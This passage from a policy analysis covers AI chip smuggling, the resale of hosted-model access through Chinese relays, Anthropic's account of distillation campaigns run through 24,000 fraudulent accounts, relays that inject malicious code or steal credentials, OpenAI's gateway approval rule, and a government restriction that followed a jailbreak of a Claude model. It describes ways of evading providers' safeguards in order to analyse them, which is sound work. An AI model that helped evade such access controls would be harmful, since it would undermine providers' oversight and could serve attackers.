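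The newest case is the second largest, after the Super Micro case, in which smugglers allegedly staged a warehouse full of dummy servers. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced the arrest on 1 October of Greg Lui, the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) identifies the company as EarthMade Computer. Prosecutors allege that in 2023 and 2024 it bought restricted servers and sent them to China through Malaysia and Singapore, with documents naming permissible end users. No court has ruled on the charges.

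EconoTimes reports that the United States did not then require licences for such servers going to Malaysia or Singapore, so the route avoided the licensing system. The payments look more suspicious than the paperwork. Between January and October 2024, EarthMade allegedly received over $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies. Shipping companies don't normally pay for the servers they carry, so EarthMade's bank had a reason to ask questions even if the suppliers saw nothing wrong.

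In one transaction, Lui allegedly sent 27 servers to Kuala Lumpur, and a co-conspirator later told a Malaysian official that the servers had gone to a buyer based in China. Malaysian officials were therefore asking about at least one shipment, though it isn't clear whether their inquiry led to the American investigation.

### Chinese-owned buyers inside the United States

All of these schemes had to get chips across a border without revealing their final destination. A foreign owner can avoid that problem by buying through an American subsidiary. A sale from Nvidia to a company in California is not normally an export, so the seller needs no export licence, even if the buyer's parent is in Shenzhen. The rule on deemed exports doesn't cover such a sale, because it applies to the release of controlled technology or source code to foreign nationals, not to the sale of servers.

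CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips*, published on 25 November 2026, identified two such buyers. One is RiCloud AI, a data centre company in San Jose whose parent is Shenzhen-based Yuxing InfoTech, according to Faisal's *CBS Investigation* (2026). RiCloud became an Nvidia partner about ten weeks after it was incorporated, and Nvidia counts sales to it as domestic in its filings.

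RiCloud then agreed to lease 300 servers to a Taiwanese whisky importer for $120 million. That is nearly 200 times the $609,000 profit the importer had made the year before, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Report sheds light on China ties of some US-based Nvidia partners*. Like the bakery's lasers, the lease fits the old red flag about products that don't suit the buyer. Companies do change their business, though, and a strange lease isn't evidence of smuggling. American authorities have not accused RiCloud or Yuxing of any violation, according to Kommersant's *CBS* (2026).

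The other company, Aivres, is a subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese technology group on the Entity List. It dropped its parent's name after Inspur was listed in March 2023. Aivres itself isn't listed and is a top-tier Nvidia partner. Trade records analysed by the *New York Times* show that it exported about $3 billion of computers with advanced Nvidia chips to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. Kommersant names the recipients as Megaspeed and Aolani, which provide AI cloud services to Chinese companies including Alibaba.

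If the chips stayed in Malaysia and Chinese companies rented them over a network, Aivres may not have broken any rule, since the United States did not restrict most such rentals until November 2026. The Justice Department, however, is leading a criminal investigation into possible export violations by Megaspeed, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Faisal reports that the United States has also put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist, but prosecutors have not proved anything against it in court.

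The CBS investigation relied on corporate filings and court records, with analysis by C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that traces sanctions evasion. Nvidia could presumably have found much of this when it chose its partners, but American law did not require it to refuse a domestic buyer because of a Chinese parent company. CBS News' follow-up, *Nvidia "core" partner is part-owned by China, has links to its military*, reported on 4 December that a partner in Southeast Asia is partly owned by the Chinese government.

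At least one seller, 2CRSi, says it acted earlier. According to Deutscher, the company, which makes servers with Nvidia chips, disclosed in October that it had received a grand jury subpoena about a client it had itself reported to the authorities.

The new American rules cover the next step in the chain. EconoTimes reports that since November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. A firm like RiCloud would qualify for that exemption if officials looked only at its own address, so whether the rules stop such firms depends largely on how strictly officials trace their ownership.

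### Why prosecutions can't give a diversion rate

The total value of prosecuted cases is not a reliable measure of how much gets through. Dennis counts about $974 million in four prosecutions since November 2025, but that figure combines goods that reached China, goods that agents stopped on the way, and, for Janford, the money that the defendants received. It also includes only $510 million of the $2.5 billion worth of servers in the Super Micro case. If all of those servers went to China, the total would be about $3 billion.

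Even with an exact total for detected cases, we wouldn't know how much smuggling there is, because that total depends partly on how investigators search, as does the failure rate of BIS's visits. With $974 million in detected cases, all smuggling would come to about $1.1 billion if investigators find nine-tenths of it, and more than $19 billion if they find one-twentieth.

A better way to estimate the number of front companies is to compare two independent searches. Suppose customs analysts identify 40 front companies, while informants identify 20, of which four are also on the analysts' list. The analysts have found a fifth of the companies known to the informants. If they have also found a fifth of all front companies, there are about 200. But careless companies are more likely to appear on both lists, which makes the estimate too low. The method also requires agencies to share lists that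 they would rather keep secret.

### How many chips, and how many components

The best-known estimate for AI chips comes from Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. They relied on incomplete evidence, such as press reports about smuggling networks and the Chinese resale market, and had to judge how much smuggling that evidence left out. The top of the range is at least 20 times the bottom, so the estimate supports little more than the claim that smuggling was substantial.

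The prosecutions allow a rough check on the median estimate. Lui's 27 servers cost about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. If each held eight chips, a common arrangement, that is about $35,000 per chip, including its share of the server. At that price, the $974 million in the prosecuted cases would buy about 28,000 chips. This is a fifth of the median estimate for 2024 alone, although the cases cover more than two years. Either most smuggling has gone unprosecuted or the median estimate is too high.

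In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China in the three months after Washington tightened its controls that spring. Its reporters used sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people who knew about the deals. Because the figure is a minimum, it is probably more reliable than the think tank's median, but it depends on the contracts being genuine and on sellers having delivered the goods. Two months before the report, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. The guilty pleas since then confirm that diversion happened, but they don't establish its scale.

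None of these estimates is meant to include chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Aivres's exports to Southeast Asia alone were worth about three times the total that Dennis counts. Whether the controls are failing therefore depends partly on whether they are meant to keep the chips out of China or to keep Chinese developers from using them.

Researchers have better data on Russia because they can obtain commercial copies of Russian customs declarations. *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (Bilousova et al., 2024), a study from the Kyiv School of Economics' research institute, found that Russia imported $8.8 billion of "battlefield goods", the items its weapons makers most need, in the first ten months of 2023. That was only about 10 percent less than before the sanctions. Imports of a wider group of critical components fell about 29 percent. These figures count goods from every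 country, including Chinese products that no Western law restricts, so they measure Russia's overall supply rather than how much Western equipment its agents diverted.

### What a mark-up reveals

Import figures in dollars can also mislead because the same spending buys fewer goods when prices rise. A 2025 study by the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies divided the value of China's exports by their quantity to get average prices. Between 2021 and 2024, China's prices for export-controlled goods rose by 87 percent for Russia and 9 percent for other countries. Russia was therefore paying about 72 percent more than if its prices had risen at the same rate as other countries' prices.

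If the prices of all Russia's battlefield imports had risen by that 87 percent, spending 10 percent below the old level would have bought only about half the old quantity (0.90 ÷ 1.87 = 0.48). The two studies cover different goods and years, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that the controls reduced Russia's supply more than the dollar figures alone imply.

A mark-up shows that a control imposes a cost, because without the control a Russian buyer could order from an ordinary distributor at the normal price. The mark-up pays for extra intermediaries, longer routes and the risk of losing the goods or going to prison, but some of it has other causes. Chinese sellers could raise prices simply because Western competitors had left, and Russian firms may overstate prices to get money out of the country. Average prices also rise when buyers switch to better models. The 72 percent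 mark-up therefore probably overstates the cost of evading the controls.

The mark-up on smuggled goods also puts an upper limit on the share that officials can be seizing. Suppose a smuggler pays $100 for a chip and sells it in China for $150, roughly the 50 percent premium that the *Financial Times* found for servers with Nvidia's B200 chips. If officials seized one shipment in three, the smuggler would take in an average of $100 per chip bought and make no profit. In general, with a mark-up of *m*, the smuggler breaks even when the share of goods seized is *m*/(1 + *m*). The true share must be lower, because part of the premium goes on freight, brokers and profit. The limit doesn't hold if the Chinese customer pays in advance and bears the loss when goods are seized, as Janford's customers may have done.

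A mark-up on diverted goods prevents more harm when those goods make up more of the final product's cost. If a missile costs $1 million to build and contains $10,000 worth of foreign chips, doubling the price of the chips adds only 1 percent to the cost, and the factory will pay it. Chips make up a large part of a data centre's cost, and an AI developer with a fixed chip budget gets a third fewer chips at a 50 percent premium. Controls that let some chips through can therefore slow an AI company considerably while barely affecting a missile factory, unless the factory can't find the right chip at any price.

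Prices don't capture the full effect of the checks, because some buyers give up or choose a different product. For example, after the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips in November 2026, companies put an unusually high number of Nvidia chips up for sale, including thousands of B300s, according to a CNBC report summarised by Deutscher. They had apparently intended the chips for data centres with Chinese customers. A licence requirement could immediately disrupt a business that rented chips openly, because it had no front companies or false papers to use instead, whereas a smuggler like Hsu had been ignoring licence requirements from the start.

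## Resold and disguised access to hosted models

Someone whom an AI provider refuses to serve only needs to use another person's account, whereas a front company still has to get its goods across a border. Public reports describe several ways to get access to such an account.

The user may open an account under a false identity, sometimes with a stolen payment card. They may use an honest customer's password or access key, either stolen or lent. Several people may share one subscription. Or the user may pay an intermediary that holds many accounts, forwards its customers' requests to the provider and returns the answers. Most of these intermediaries seem to serve China, where people call them transfer stations. English-language reports often call them relays.

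A false identity hides the customer's name, but the account's record still shows one customer's behaviour. A relay hides more, because the provider sees the relay's network address instead of the user's, and one account's record may mix requests from dozens of unrelated users. Closing the account interrupts access for all of them but doesn't reveal who they are.

Some buyers of resold access are attackers. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported that attacks had risen markedly since September and that attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Because open models were good enough for some of these attackers, ending resale would probably not have prevented the rise.

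### Sixteen million exchanges with Claude

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on the results. Training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers is called distillation, and developers routinely use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models. Using it on Claude in this way broke Anthropic's terms of service, and the developers were in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve.

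| Developer | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | What linked the accounts to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies on political topics | Request metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of tools and computers, image recognition | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
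| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

Anthropic also compared network addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three attributions. A shared payment method shows that accounts belong together, and a researcher's details can then show whose they are. But Anthropic described this evidence without publishing it. The company also competes with the accused firms and supports chip export controls, which it said the campaigns justify.

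OpenAI similarly told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and harvested its models' answers, according to Just Security, a law and policy website. In April a White House memo also warned of Chinese distillation campaigns that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts. These statements may not be fully independent, because Anthropic had been sharing technical evidence with other AI companies and the authorities.

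The accounts were hard to spot one at a time. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is about 700 each, which a programmer working with a coding agent could reach quite quickly. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, so each must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges, but it used several types of account to make the link between them less obvious. The requests could also look harmless. One that Anthropic paraphrased asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. It became suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

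Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still active. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The developers got their access through commercial resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers, so a single account could have served both an AI laboratory and a student. Anthropic didn't say how many of the 24,000 accounts the developers had opened themselves.

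Anthropic responded by building new detection software and tightening its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the three routes fraudsters had exploited most. It is also trying to make Claude's answers less useful for training a copy without making them worse for honest customers.

### The customers of a relay

Qian (2026) argues in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* that Anthropic and the White House misunderstood the market they described. Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, found that AI laboratories are a small part of it. Students, professors, programmers, hobbyists and ordinary companies all use relays, which advertise on shopping sites and messaging apps. Users compare the relays in public rankings of price and reliability.

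Anthropic's strictness probably increased demand for relays. People in China can generally reach other Western AI tools, such as ChatGPT, with a virtual private network, a foreign phone number and an international payment method, according to *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*. Claude users who take the same precautions often report that Anthropic has suspended them anyway, a risk that relay customers avoid because they have no Claude account of their own.

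The market has a supply chain much like that of a diversion scheme. Some merchants obtain accounts in bulk, others sell ways to pass sign-up checks, the relay operates the service, and smaller resellers buy from the relay. Most participants handle only one or two of these steps, so Qian expects the trade to survive the loss of any one participant. She writes that a new relay can replace a banned one within hours.

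Qian also reports, from informal conversations and desk research, that agents recruit people in poorer countries to pass identity checks in person. Matching a selfie to a passport can't expose this, because both belong to the same real person. That person may later take the blame for what someone else does in their name.

Relays are common in academic research too. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 relays in the published code of 187 AI papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Individuals who disclosed no clear identity ran 15 of the 17. Only one had a valid corporate registration in China, and four had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results.

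Most of these customers want to write software or finish a paper, but the provider refuses them because of where they live. Their requests make relays more useful to the few customers with worse intentions, whose own requests reach the provider mixed in with thousands of innocent ones.

### What the audit of relays measured

*OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (roughly "OpenAI offers Justin Sun an amnesty", 2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, reported that relays performed up to 47.21 percent worse than the official service and failed 45.83 percent of identity tests. Both figures come from the study by Zhang and colleagues.

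The researchers tested three of the 17 relays, though Qian writes that they audited all 17. They bought access to eight models from each of the three, for 24 combinations of relay and model, and none of the models was Claude.

The largest gap between the official service and a relay, for any model on any test, was 47.21 percentage points. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82 percent of a set of medical exam questions correctly through the official service, but about 36.6 percent through the worst relay. Averaged over the models tested, the gaps were much smaller, ranging from 2.64 to 9.81 points on advanced mathematics and science and from about 15 to 17 points on medical and legal questions.

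The researchers got the second figure by fingerprinting the models. They sent each relay a fixed set of questions, compared the answers with those of known models and picked the closest match. In 11 of the 24 cases (45.83 percent), that was a different model from the one the relay had advertised.

The two figures mostly reflect different faults. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity test at all three relays, including the one with the 47-point gap. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the relays supplied the real model but cut back the costly reasoning it does before answering.

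Not all 11 failures look like fraud. At two relays, the supposed GPT-5 resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model that is far cheaper to run. But in four cases the closest match was a newer or larger model from the same family, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A relay would be unlikely to save money that way, so the test may have failed to distinguish similar models, or the relay may have routed requests carelessly.

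The fingerprinting method was right 96 percent of the time in a controlled trial, but it may do worse against a seller who is trying to avoid detection. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, a study of the same problem, found that statistical tests on a model's text fail against subtle substitutions. The audit provides good evidence that some relays sell the wrong model, but not a reliable estimate of how many do.

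### Why relays are cheap

Smuggled chips generally sell above their list price, whereas relays sell model access below the official price. Qian puts the usual discount on Claude at 70 to 90 percent. In *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a Chinese user wrote that dozens of relays on the shopping site Taobao charged between a tenth and a fifth of the official price. Okta, which sells sign-in software, reports in *Free tokens for sale* that one relay told its customers they would pay 5 to 15 percent of the official price. Huxiu gives a range of 5 to 30 percent for access from pooled accounts but cites no source.

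Buying through an open intermediary costs slightly more than buying direct. Huxiu reports that OpenRouter, which gives customers access to more than 300 models through one connection, charges the developers' prices plus a 5.5 percent fee on deposits.

A chip smuggler usually has to buy the chip at close to the market price, while a relay can often get model access far below the official price for reasons that have little to do with identity checks or regional bans. That discount is therefore weak evidence that the checks and bans cost relays almost nothing to evade.

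Much of the discount seems to come from the providers' own offers. A subscription has a flat monthly price, so a heavy user can get far more from it than the same money would buy at per-request rates. Some relays split one subscription among several customers. Others pool accounts that come with free credit for new customers or start-ups. The relay that Okta quoted, a small one with 881 users, explained its prices this way.

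Theft can lower resellers' costs further. Willison (2026), a programmer, summarised an investigation by Matt Lenhard that found resellers using stolen credit cards and reversing payments after using the service. A relay that pays nothing for an account can sell access at almost any price. Qian considers it hard to verify how much of the supply is stolen.

In the sample studied by Zhang and colleagues, relays seem to substitute models more to increase profit than to offer a discount. The study gives prices for three cases in which a relay appeared to sell the wrong model. The relay charged the official price in one, 9 percent more in another and about seven times the official price in the third. Across all 24 cases, price did not predict how far a model's accuracy fell. The researchers chose popular relays that covered the models they wanted to test, so the cheapest relays may behave differently.

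Relays may also earn money by selling records of their customers' conversations. Every request and answer passes through the relay, and a long record of Claude solving real programming problems would be useful for training another model. Several Chinese developers told Qian that relays make their real profit from these sales, but she could not verify that relays sell the records systematically.

Some low prices are promotional. Justin Sun, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur in Huxiu's title, said his relay, b.ai, spent at least 100,000 yuan (around $14,000) a day on subsidies after its launch in May 2026.

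### What the checks cost a relay

A fairer measure of the checks' cost would compare the relay's price with what a legal customer pays for the same kind of access. Suppose, with invented figures, that a $200 subscription provides usage that would cost $1,500 at the official rate for individual requests. If a relay sells the same usage for $300, its customers pay 80 percent less than the official rate but 50 percent more than a legal subscriber who uses the full allowance. That premium is about the same as on the smuggled servers in the *Financial Times* report.

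In the same example, closing an account early hurts a relay more than making the identity check more expensive to pass. Suppose that getting an account through the check costs $30. (Qian mentions that iris scans for a cryptocurrency project sold for less.) The relay then pays $230 for $1,500 worth of usage, or about 15 percent of the official rate. Doubling the cost of passing the check would raise this only to 17 percent. But if the provider closed the account after $150 worth of usage, the relay would have paid $230 for usage that costs $150 at the official rate.

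A provider can do more damage to a relay by finding resold accounts quickly than by making its sign-up form stricter. This works less well against a relay that uses stolen cards, since it hasn't paid for the subscription. Its only cost would be the $30, or 20 percent of the official rate after an early closure.

Sign-up checks could still help where fraudsters open accounts automatically. Okta recommends requiring a passkey, a login credential tied to the user's device, and says it has not seen passkeys used in any sign-up fraud campaign it tracks. However, Okta sells software for requiring passkeys, and fraudsters have little reason to use them while many sites allow sign-ups without them.

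Relays also put their own customers at risk. According to Huxiu's summary, *Your Agent Is Mine* tested 28 paid relays and 400 free ones. Nine inserted malicious code into the answers, 17 tried to use cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one stole cryptocurrency. Anyone who plans a crime through a relay also reveals the plan to the relay's operator, who may sell it or use it for blackmail.

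These risks probably deter banks more than students or criminals. The low price means that the people the checks are supposed to keep out can still afford access, but given the risks, it doesn't show that evading the checks has few drawbacks.

### OpenAI's approval rule

In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would start vetting intermediaries. Since 20 November, a service that gives others direct access to OpenAI's models has needed the company's prior approval, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). The rule explicitly covers model routers, which pass each request to one of several models, and AI gateways, which manage a customer's connections to models.

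Approved partners must keep safeguards that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected violations, and coordinate enforcement. Eastmoney's *OpenAI更新使用政策，模型路由器、AI网关提供访问权限前需经审批* (2026), a short Chinese news report on the change, also lists these duties. Huxiu interprets coordination to mean that a user banned by one service may not use another. The other two reports are less specific on this point.

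An app doesn't need approval just because it uses a model for its own features. For example, a travel site can use GPT to suggest itineraries, but a site that sells general access to GPT has to apply for approval.

The updated policy also restricts using OpenAI's models or their answers to train substitutes. A relay is convenient for collecting answers because so many pass through it. According to Huxiu, OpenAI promises to base enforcement on documented conduct and to reconsider a restriction if the other party's behaviour or safeguards improve enough, but it has published few details of how this will work.

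### An identifier without a name

When a gateway sends all its customers' requests through one account, OpenAI must normally either tolerate an abuser or cut off the whole gateway. The gateway can avoid this by attaching to each request an identifier that distinguishes the user without naming them. Huxiu calls this identifier SafetyID, probably the "safety identifier" in OpenAI's developer guide *Safety best practices*.

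The guide tells developers to make the identifier by hashing a username or email address. Hashing turns text into a string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, but the string is hard to turn back into the text. OpenAI can therefore see that 40 suspicious requests came from one person without learning who it is.

If OpenAI's software detects possible abuse, it may hold back an answer while it runs more checks. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, when the company is highly confident of a violation, it blocks the user's identifier from its models. Suppose one of a gateway's 5,000 customers tries to break into a hospital's network. OpenAI can block that customer without blocking the other 4,999, provided the gateway has labelled them honestly.

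The blocked customer can still return with a new email address, which produces a new identifier, or keep the old address and move to another gateway. The second gateway will produce the same identifier only if it hashes the same address in the same way. If it hashes usernames instead, or adds a secret value to each address before hashing, he will look like a new user to OpenAI. To enforce bans across services, the gateways' operators would have to agree on a common method or share lists of banned customers.

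A shared hashing method would make the identifier less private, because anyone who knew the method and had a list of email addresses could hash each address and look for matches. OpenAI could use the identifier to recognise a banned user at a second gateway, but also to recognise its own customers there.

The identifier also doesn't help a gateway investigate a user it knows nothing about. Users of b.ai can sign in with a cryptocurrency wallet and pay anonymously, and Huxiu concludes that the service must either change substantially or stop selling access to GPT. B.ai could hash a wallet address as easily as an email address, so OpenAI could still block individual wallets. But a blocked user could get a new wallet for almost nothing, and b.ai wouldn't know whom to question about a suspicious request.

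### Gateways and distributors compared

An approved gateway is the counterpart of the distributor that ordered the Ohio milling machine, but the two resell on different terms.

| | Distributor of a controlled machine | Approved gateway to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Who permits the resale | The government, through the export licence | OpenAI |
| What the permission covers | Particular goods and destinations | A continuing service |
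| What the maker learns about the final user | A name and a declared use, if the distributor provides them | At most an identifier, but also the requests themselves |
| Who investigates a suspicious customer | The distributor, the maker or officials | The gateway, in coordination with OpenAI |
| Main penalty | A fine, prison or loss of access to US exports | Loss of access to the models |

BIS's programme for approved data centres abroad is a closer precedent than the re-export licence, because it judged operators partly on how they vet their own customers. OpenAI likewise examines the intermediary and then leaves much of the vetting to it. OpenAI therefore doesn't have to review every user of every gateway, but the quality of the vetting depends on how careful each gateway is.

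OpenAI's rule should be easier to enforce than the EU's compulsory clause against resale to Russia, because OpenAI still sees the requests after it approves a gateway and can compare the gateway's reports with what the gateway's customers do. If a gateway never reports a violation but OpenAI's own software flags hundreds, OpenAI can ask why and suspend the gateway the same day.

Export law also reaches further than OpenAI's rule. American re-export rules can apply to a foreign company that buys the machine from the distributor, even if it has never signed anything with the manufacturer. OpenAI's rule binds only those who depend on its service or have agreed to its terms. Someone who resells GPT through stolen accounts may be breaking criminal law, but OpenAI can't deter them by threatening to withdraw an approval they never applied for.

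### Who the rule doesn't reach

Relays that run on stolen or pooled accounts won't apply for approval, since an honest application would reveal where they get their access. The new rule gives OpenAI a clearer reason to close those accounts but doesn't help it find them. The rule is most useful for separating lawful gateways from the rest, which lets business customers ask sellers for proof of approval.

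An unapproved relay might also buy its access from an approved gateway. The gateway would then be the one dealing with a disguised reseller, which might look like a single user working around the clock on hundreds of unrelated projects. A careful gateway would notice this, but it would have a financial incentive to ignore it because the reseller is also one of its best customers.

The exemption for apps will cause disputes. A homework app that forwards any question to GPT under its own logo gives users much the same access as a gateway, but its developer could describe the chat window as one of the app's own features. The rule also doesn't cover colleagues who share a password, and it applies to only one company's models. A relay cut off from GPT can still sell access to Claude, Gemini and Chinese models if it can get them.

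Huxiu sees a commercial motive in OpenAI's decision to license intermediaries instead of banning them all. Cheap relays take revenue from OpenAI, but approved ones can bring in customers OpenAI struggles to reach, handle small, risky accounts at their own expense, and watch for distillation. Approval may also protect large gateways from smaller competitors. Huxiu considers OpenRouter, which the payments company Stripe agreed to buy in August for a reported $7.5 billion, best placed to win approval. Huxiu acknowledges that parts of this argument are speculation. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's stated aim is to keep safeguards consistent wherever people use its models.

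The rule can serve both safety and OpenAI's commercial interests. A gateway that does nothing about misuse leaves a gap in OpenAI's safeguards, and someone has to be responsible for closing it. The restriction on training substitute models is harder to defend on safety grounds alone, because it protects OpenAI's business whether or not the new model would be dangerous.

The conflict of interest is also greater than in export control. BIS doesn't sell milling machines, so it gains nothing by refusing a distributor. OpenAI sells direct access to the same models as the gateways it approves, and could use a safety review to reject a competitor that undercuts it. If OpenAI published its criteria, how many applicants it rejects, and why, outsiders could judge whether it was misusing reviews in this way.

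## When governments decide who may use a hosted model

OpenAI can turn away a gateway because nobody may resell its models without its permission. A government, however, needs a law that allows it to keep someone off a hosted model. American export law is the obvious candidate, but Congress and BIS wrote it mainly for goods, software and know-how that move between places or people, while a hosted model stays on its provider's servers.

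### From rented computers to model weights

In January 2009 BIS addressed the question in an advisory opinion, its written answer to someone who asks how the rules apply to particular facts. The request concerned companies that rent out computing capacity for customers to store data or run programs. BIS decided that this service was not subject to the EAR as long as the provider doesn't itself export controlled software or technology, according to a summary by the lawyer Thomas DeButts (2014).

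In a 2011 opinion, BIS saw no problem with a cloud company using foreign technicians, because the company is not an exporter. The lawyer Clif Burns (2013), who summarised the opinion in a talk, complained that nobody had mentioned the company's customers.

The opinion closest to the case of a hosted model dates from November 2014. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) was asked about online shops whose customers use a program in the cloud without ever downloading it. According to DeButts, BIS confirmed that giving someone this kind of access to export-controlled software doesn't export the software to them.

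These opinions are good evidence of how BIS understood "export" but weaker evidence of how it would treat an AI model. A hosted accounting program produces accounts, and nobody had asked BIS about a program that might write a cyberattack on a power company at a customer's request.

The deemed-export rule doesn't easily fill the gap. It treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's country. But BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* The rule also leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An American factory can therefore let an Indian engineer run a controlled program, but may need a licence to show her the program's source code.

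In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule put the unpublished weights of the most powerful models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations, on the control list. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and removed the entry in November 2026. Even if BIS had enforced it, the entry would have restricted copies of the weights but not ordinary use of a model on its provider's servers.

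### Weights, access and answers

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes three things an export control on a model might cover: the weights, the dangerous content the model can produce, and any use of the running model.

Suppose the Indian engineer works for the Ohio manufacturer and uses a hosted model. She never receives the model's weights. If the developer sent them to her, it would be handing over the technology itself, which is the clearest case for control. A control on weights would therefore mostly affect the developer's own foreign staff, and Rozenshtein points out that some of them might be the people needed to fix a security problem.

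The answer she receives may contain controlled technology if it explains how to build a spindle precise enough for entry 2B001. The provider may then have made a deemed export to India, even though the server and the engineer are both in Ohio. Advice on wording an email contains no controlled technology, and much technical advice is also exempt because the EAR don't cover published information. However, a capable model may work out something that nobody has published.

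Controlling what the model answers would match the risk more closely than controlling who may use it, since her emails would need no licence. But the provider would have to recognise controlled technology in millions of conversations, and classifying even a single machine tool can require a specialist.

Controlling access is simpler to administer because the provider does not have to review what the customer asks the model. It is also the hardest option to reconcile with the cloud opinions.

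### Three proposals for remote use

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that cloud companies adopt the know-your-customer checks used in banking. The companies would verify any customer renting enough computing power to train a frontier model, keep records, and report high-risk customers to the government, which could then restrict their access. The government would adjust the threshold as technology changed. The scheme is aimed at people who build models. Someone who misuses a finished model needs far less computing power and would normally stay below the threshold.

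BIS proposed a broader rule in January 2024. It would have required American cloud companies, and the foreign firms that resell their services, to identify every foreign customer, however little they rented, and to report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The Commerce Department could also have barred particular customers or whole countries. The proposal was still pending in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the Biden-era order behind its AI reporting requirement, and BIS seems never to have finalised it. The nearest rule now in force is the November 2026 rule requiring data centres to investigate who rents their advanced chips.

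The third proposal, U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act*, would change the export control statute. It would let the Commerce Department control a foreign person's use of an American item over a network if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Its supporters mainly have chips in mind. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an endorsement from a Washington advocacy group, presents the bill as a way to stop adversaries from renting chips they aren't allowed to buy. But the bill covers any item under that statute, so it could probably reach a hosted model too.

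The bill would also extend the department's power to notify individual companies of a licence requirement, so that it covers remote access. The department would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations, but that duty doesn't clearly apply to a letter to one company.

The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, and the Senate sent it to its banking committee, according to The Lobby's tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*. PolicySoup's tracker, also titled *Remote Access Security Act*, lists the bill in the same committee. It was therefore not law in June, when the Commerce Department needed the power it would grant.

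### Eighteen days in June

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were released on 9 June 2026. Within three days, the Amazon researchers' report on getting around Fable's safeguards had reached the government.

The two sides disagree about what happened next. According to David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser whose account Rozenshtein summarises, a trusted partner of both sides demonstrated the jailbreak. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. He also said the flaw could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

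Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. The company argued that if such a finding justified recalling a model, no leading developer could release a new one.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring the company to get an individual licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign national access to it, anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but didn't explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) says the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic turned off both models for everyone that evening, including Americans.

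The directive was one of BIS's "is informed" letters, which take effect immediately and which the government does not publish. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, often before publishing a broader rule. No earlier letter had covered every foreigner in the world.

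On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick 12 questions. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) asks, among other things, what evidence Lutnick had relied on, what would persuade him to lift the requirement, and who would decide. On 23 June Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff had lost access, sued the government.

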